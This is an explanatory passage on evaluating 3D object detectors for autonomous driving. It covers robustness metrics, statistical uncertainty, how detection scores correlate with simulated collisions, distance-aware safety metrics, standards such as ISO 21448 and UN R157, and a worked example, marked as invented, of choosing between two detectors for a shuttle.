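A single score for all altered scenes can hide poor performance in one condition, just as a single natural score can. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the camera-based detector FCOS3D under simulated conditions. Its mAP was 29.8 on clean images, 27.3 in sunlight, 18.0 in fog, 17.0 in rain and 2.1 in snow. The mean of the four altered conditions is 16.1, which hides both the small drop in sunlight and the near-total failure in snow.

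The report should also distinguish a missed object from a misclassified one. Winter and colleagues propose two scores for this. AP-loc is average precision with all classes merged into one, so it measures whether the detector finds objects. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of true objects that the detector both finds and classifies correctly.

Under one EBAD attack, YOLOv3's mAP fell by 74.5%, but its AP-loc fell by only 19.5% and its CSR by 51.0%. The detector still found most objects but misclassified many of them. A car would probably still brake for a van misclassified as a truck, but it might drive through a red light misclassified as green. Missed objects also lower CSR, so it doesn't measure classification alone.

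Results before and after the change should come from the same scenes. Suppose a tester darkens scenes with 1,000 pedestrians and gets these counts:

| | Found after darkening | Missed after darkening |
|---|---|---|
| Found before | 820 | 80 |
| Missed before | 20 | 80 |

Recall falls from 90% to 84%. If the two figures came from different sets of 1,000 independent pedestrians, the standard error of the 6-point loss would be about 1.5 points. With paired results it is about 1.0 point, because the 900 pedestrians whose result didn't change add no noise. The table also identifies the 80 newly missed pedestrians, the ones a developer needs to look at.

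Pedestrians in the same recording aren't independent, so the uncertainty is larger than a calculation that treats them as independent would suggest. To estimate it, the tester can draw whole recordings at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, and then recalculate the loss. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give a reasonable range. This also works for AP, which has no simple formula for its error.

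A report of adversarial scores has to include the limits on each change, the search method and the number of queries. Limits with the same name can mean different things. Winter and colleagues found that one attack's limit caps the total change to a pixel, while another's caps the change at each step. In their benchmark, the attack with the smallest maximum pixel change also altered images more visibly, by a measure based on human perception, than an attack with a larger maximum.

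Gupta and Passerone propose a similar but broader list for future benchmarks, which they haven't yet tried out. They want precision and recall for each class under clean, corrupted and adversarial conditions, and curves showing how performance falls as severity rises. They also ask for query counts, random seeds, the number of trials and uncertainty estimates, as well as collision and emergency-braking rates from simulated driving. The list leaves out the share of altered labels that people judged correct, so readers can't tell how many of the failures are real.

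### Do detection scores predict collisions?

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested this in the driving simulator CARLA. They trained eight types of lidar-based detector and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, giving 16 detectors. They tested each detector on the same 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense traffic, with the same planner choosing the car's path. They then correlated each detection score with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

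| Measure of detection | Correlation with collisions | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) | 0.907 | 0.852 |
| AP | 0.903 | 0.805 |
| Average error in the planned path | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Error at the end of the planned path | 0.653 | 0.703 |

(The table shows correlations without their signs.)

AP therefore predicted collisions well, and computing the detection scores took about four minutes, compared with three days of simulated driving per detector. When the researchers gave nearby objects more weight in AP, its correlation with collisions rose to 0.955, but its correlation with the driving score fell. They explain that this weighting favours cautious cars that complete less of their route.

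These correlations are probably higher than a developer should expect in practice. Half of the detectors were only partly trained, which widens the range of quality and makes a strong correlation easier to get. The detection scores also came from the same drives as the collisions, not from a separate test set. With only 16 detectors, the true correlation for AP could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.97, even among similar detectors. All of them were used with one planner, which also received the lane and traffic-light states directly from the simulator. The researchers didn't test altered scenes, so the study can't show whether adversarial accuracy predicts anything about driving.

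*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker correlations with collisions in simulations: 0.699 for mAP and 0.806 for NDS. It also uses a score that measures whether a predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car and doesn't place it too far away. That score's correlation with collisions was 0.814, and averaging it with NDS raised the correlation to 0.925. Averaging two scores can therefore be useful if the average has been checked against collisions, but no comparable check supports averaging natural and adversarial accuracy.

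Liao and colleagues also changed how SparseDrive, a complete driving model, learns to detect objects, giving more weight to the side of an object that faces the car. The collision rate of its planned paths on nuScenes fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs, while NDS fell from 52.4 to 51.5. A developer who selected models by NDS alone would have kept the version with more collisions. But the recorded road users in nuScenes can't react to a planned path, so these percentages aren't crash rates.

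### A pedestrian at 10 metres and one at 80

AP treats a missed pedestrian 80 metres away as seriously as one 10 metres away. For a car, the difference depends on whether it still has room to stop:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking deceleration)

A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 21 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 7 m/s². If its detector misses a pedestrian at 80 metres, the car can travel another 59 metres before it has to start reacting. That takes more than four seconds, or over 60 frames at 15 frames per second, and the detector only has to find the pedestrian in some of them. If the detector first finds the pedestrian at 10 metres, the car can't stop in time.

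Schreier and colleagues weighted objects by the inverse of their distance, so a pedestrian 10 metres away counts eight times as much as one 80 metres away. But the danger also depends on speed and direction. At 108 km/h, the car needs about 79 metres to stop, so it has to detect a pedestrian 80 metres away almost immediately. A person walking behind the car is in less danger than one about to step in front of it.

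Other measures take more of the situation into account. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses safe-distance formulas to work out which objects the car could collide with, and penalises the detector for missing those. One detection system had a lower mAP on a simulated rural road than on KITTI (0.22 compared with 0.37), but a higher safety score (0.58 compared with 0.47). Presumably, many of the objects it missed on the rural road posed no risk of collision. According to the paper, a good score doesn't guarantee a safe vehicle.

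Another approach is to measure how much detection errors would affect driving. The measure in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) gives less weight to distant objects, although nobody programmed it to. When it disagreed with standard measures about a scene, people agreed with it 79% of the time. There is reason for caution, because Schreier and colleagues found that their own planner-based measures, which work differently, predicted collisions less well than AP. Until researchers settle which measure works best, recall by distance at the car's normal speeds is a reasonable choice because it is easy to calculate and understand.

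### Rubbish bins that stop a car

Testing the complete system shows which of a detector's mistakes affect driving. *Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this in a simulator with version 7.0 of Apollo, Baidu's driving software.

The program TrashFuzz moves ordinary roadside objects such as bins, benches and trees. It follows placement rules from public guidelines, so it never puts a bin in the middle of the road, for example. After each simulated drive, it calculates how close the car came to breaking a traffic law. It then builds on the move that had the greatest effect.

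Apollo broke 15 of the 24 Chinese traffic laws that the simulator could test. The researchers listed 82 specific ways to break these laws. With no added objects, Apollo committed an average of 7 of these violations, so some of its problems have nothing to do with the objects. The average rose to 13.25 with one object and 19.75 with seven, in searches of up to 620 simulated drives each. If the test without objects used fewer drives, some of the increase may come from the larger number of attempts.

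In most cases the car hesitated or failed to move on, for instance because it mistook a bin for a pedestrian and waited for it to cross. In one case, an arrangement of bins led Apollo to read a red light as green. In a detection test, mistaking a bin for a pedestrian would be one false detection among thousands, but here it kept the car waiting. The study reports no AP for Apollo's detectors, so it doesn't show whether a detector with a higher AP would have avoided these failures. Simulated bins may also be easier than real bins to mistake for people.

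### What standards and regulations require

ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are particularly relevant to perception testing. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, such as a camera system failing to recognise a pedestrian in glare. Developers who follow it look for conditions that trigger such failures, test known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and justify the remaining risk. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including its training data and robustness. Under both, developers set and defend their own numerical targets.

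UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a system limited to 60 km/h to detect road users at least 46 metres ahead. The system must also have a way to deal with conditions that shorten this range, such as slowing down or handing control back to the driver. But none of the three documents sets a threshold for adversarial accuracy, so a carmaker has to choose its own and explain it.

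### Choosing between two detectors

Suppose a company is choosing a detector for a shuttle that drives in a city at up to 50 km/h. Before testing, the company decided that the detector may miss at most 2% of pedestrians within 25 metres in any condition the shuttle operates in. All the figures here are invented.

| Measurement | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| mAP on the natural test set | 62 | 60 |
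| Objects found in the fixed set of altered scenes | 55% | 70% |
| Objects still found after a fresh search with equal budgets | 50% | 57% |
| Pedestrians within 25 metres missed, clear weather | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Pedestrians within 25 metres missed, real low sun | 6% | 3% |
| False pedestrians in the shuttle's path per 1,000 km | 5 | 20 |

In the first two rows, A is 2 points better on natural data and B is 15 points better on the fixed set of altered scenes, so neither detector is clearly the better choice. But the fixed set consists largely of scenes on which an earlier version of A failed. On the fresh search, which favours neither detector, B's lead is 7 points.

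The company then breaks down A's lead in natural accuracy by distance and finds that it comes from cars more than 60 metres away. The shuttle can stop within about 21 metres, so this lead matters little for it. B is better at detecting nearby pedestrians, both in clear weather and in recordings made in real low sun.

However, B would make the shuttle brake unnecessarily four times as often, which could injure standing passengers. The company raises B's confidence threshold until B, like A, reports only 5 false pedestrians per 1,000 km. B now misses 0.7% of nearby pedestrians in clear weather and 4% in low sun, still fewer than A. Resampling whole recordings gives a range of 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points for the difference in low sun, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

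B is the better detector for this shuttle, but it misses twice as many pedestrians in low sun as the company allows. The company can improve B and test it again on new recordings, or release it only for conditions in which it meets the limit. A restricted release requires the shuttle to recognise low sun reliably and stop in time, which the company needs to test separately. Simulated drives should also confirm that B's remaining errors don't cause collisions. A detects distant cars better, so it could be the better choice for a vehicle that travels at 108 km/h.
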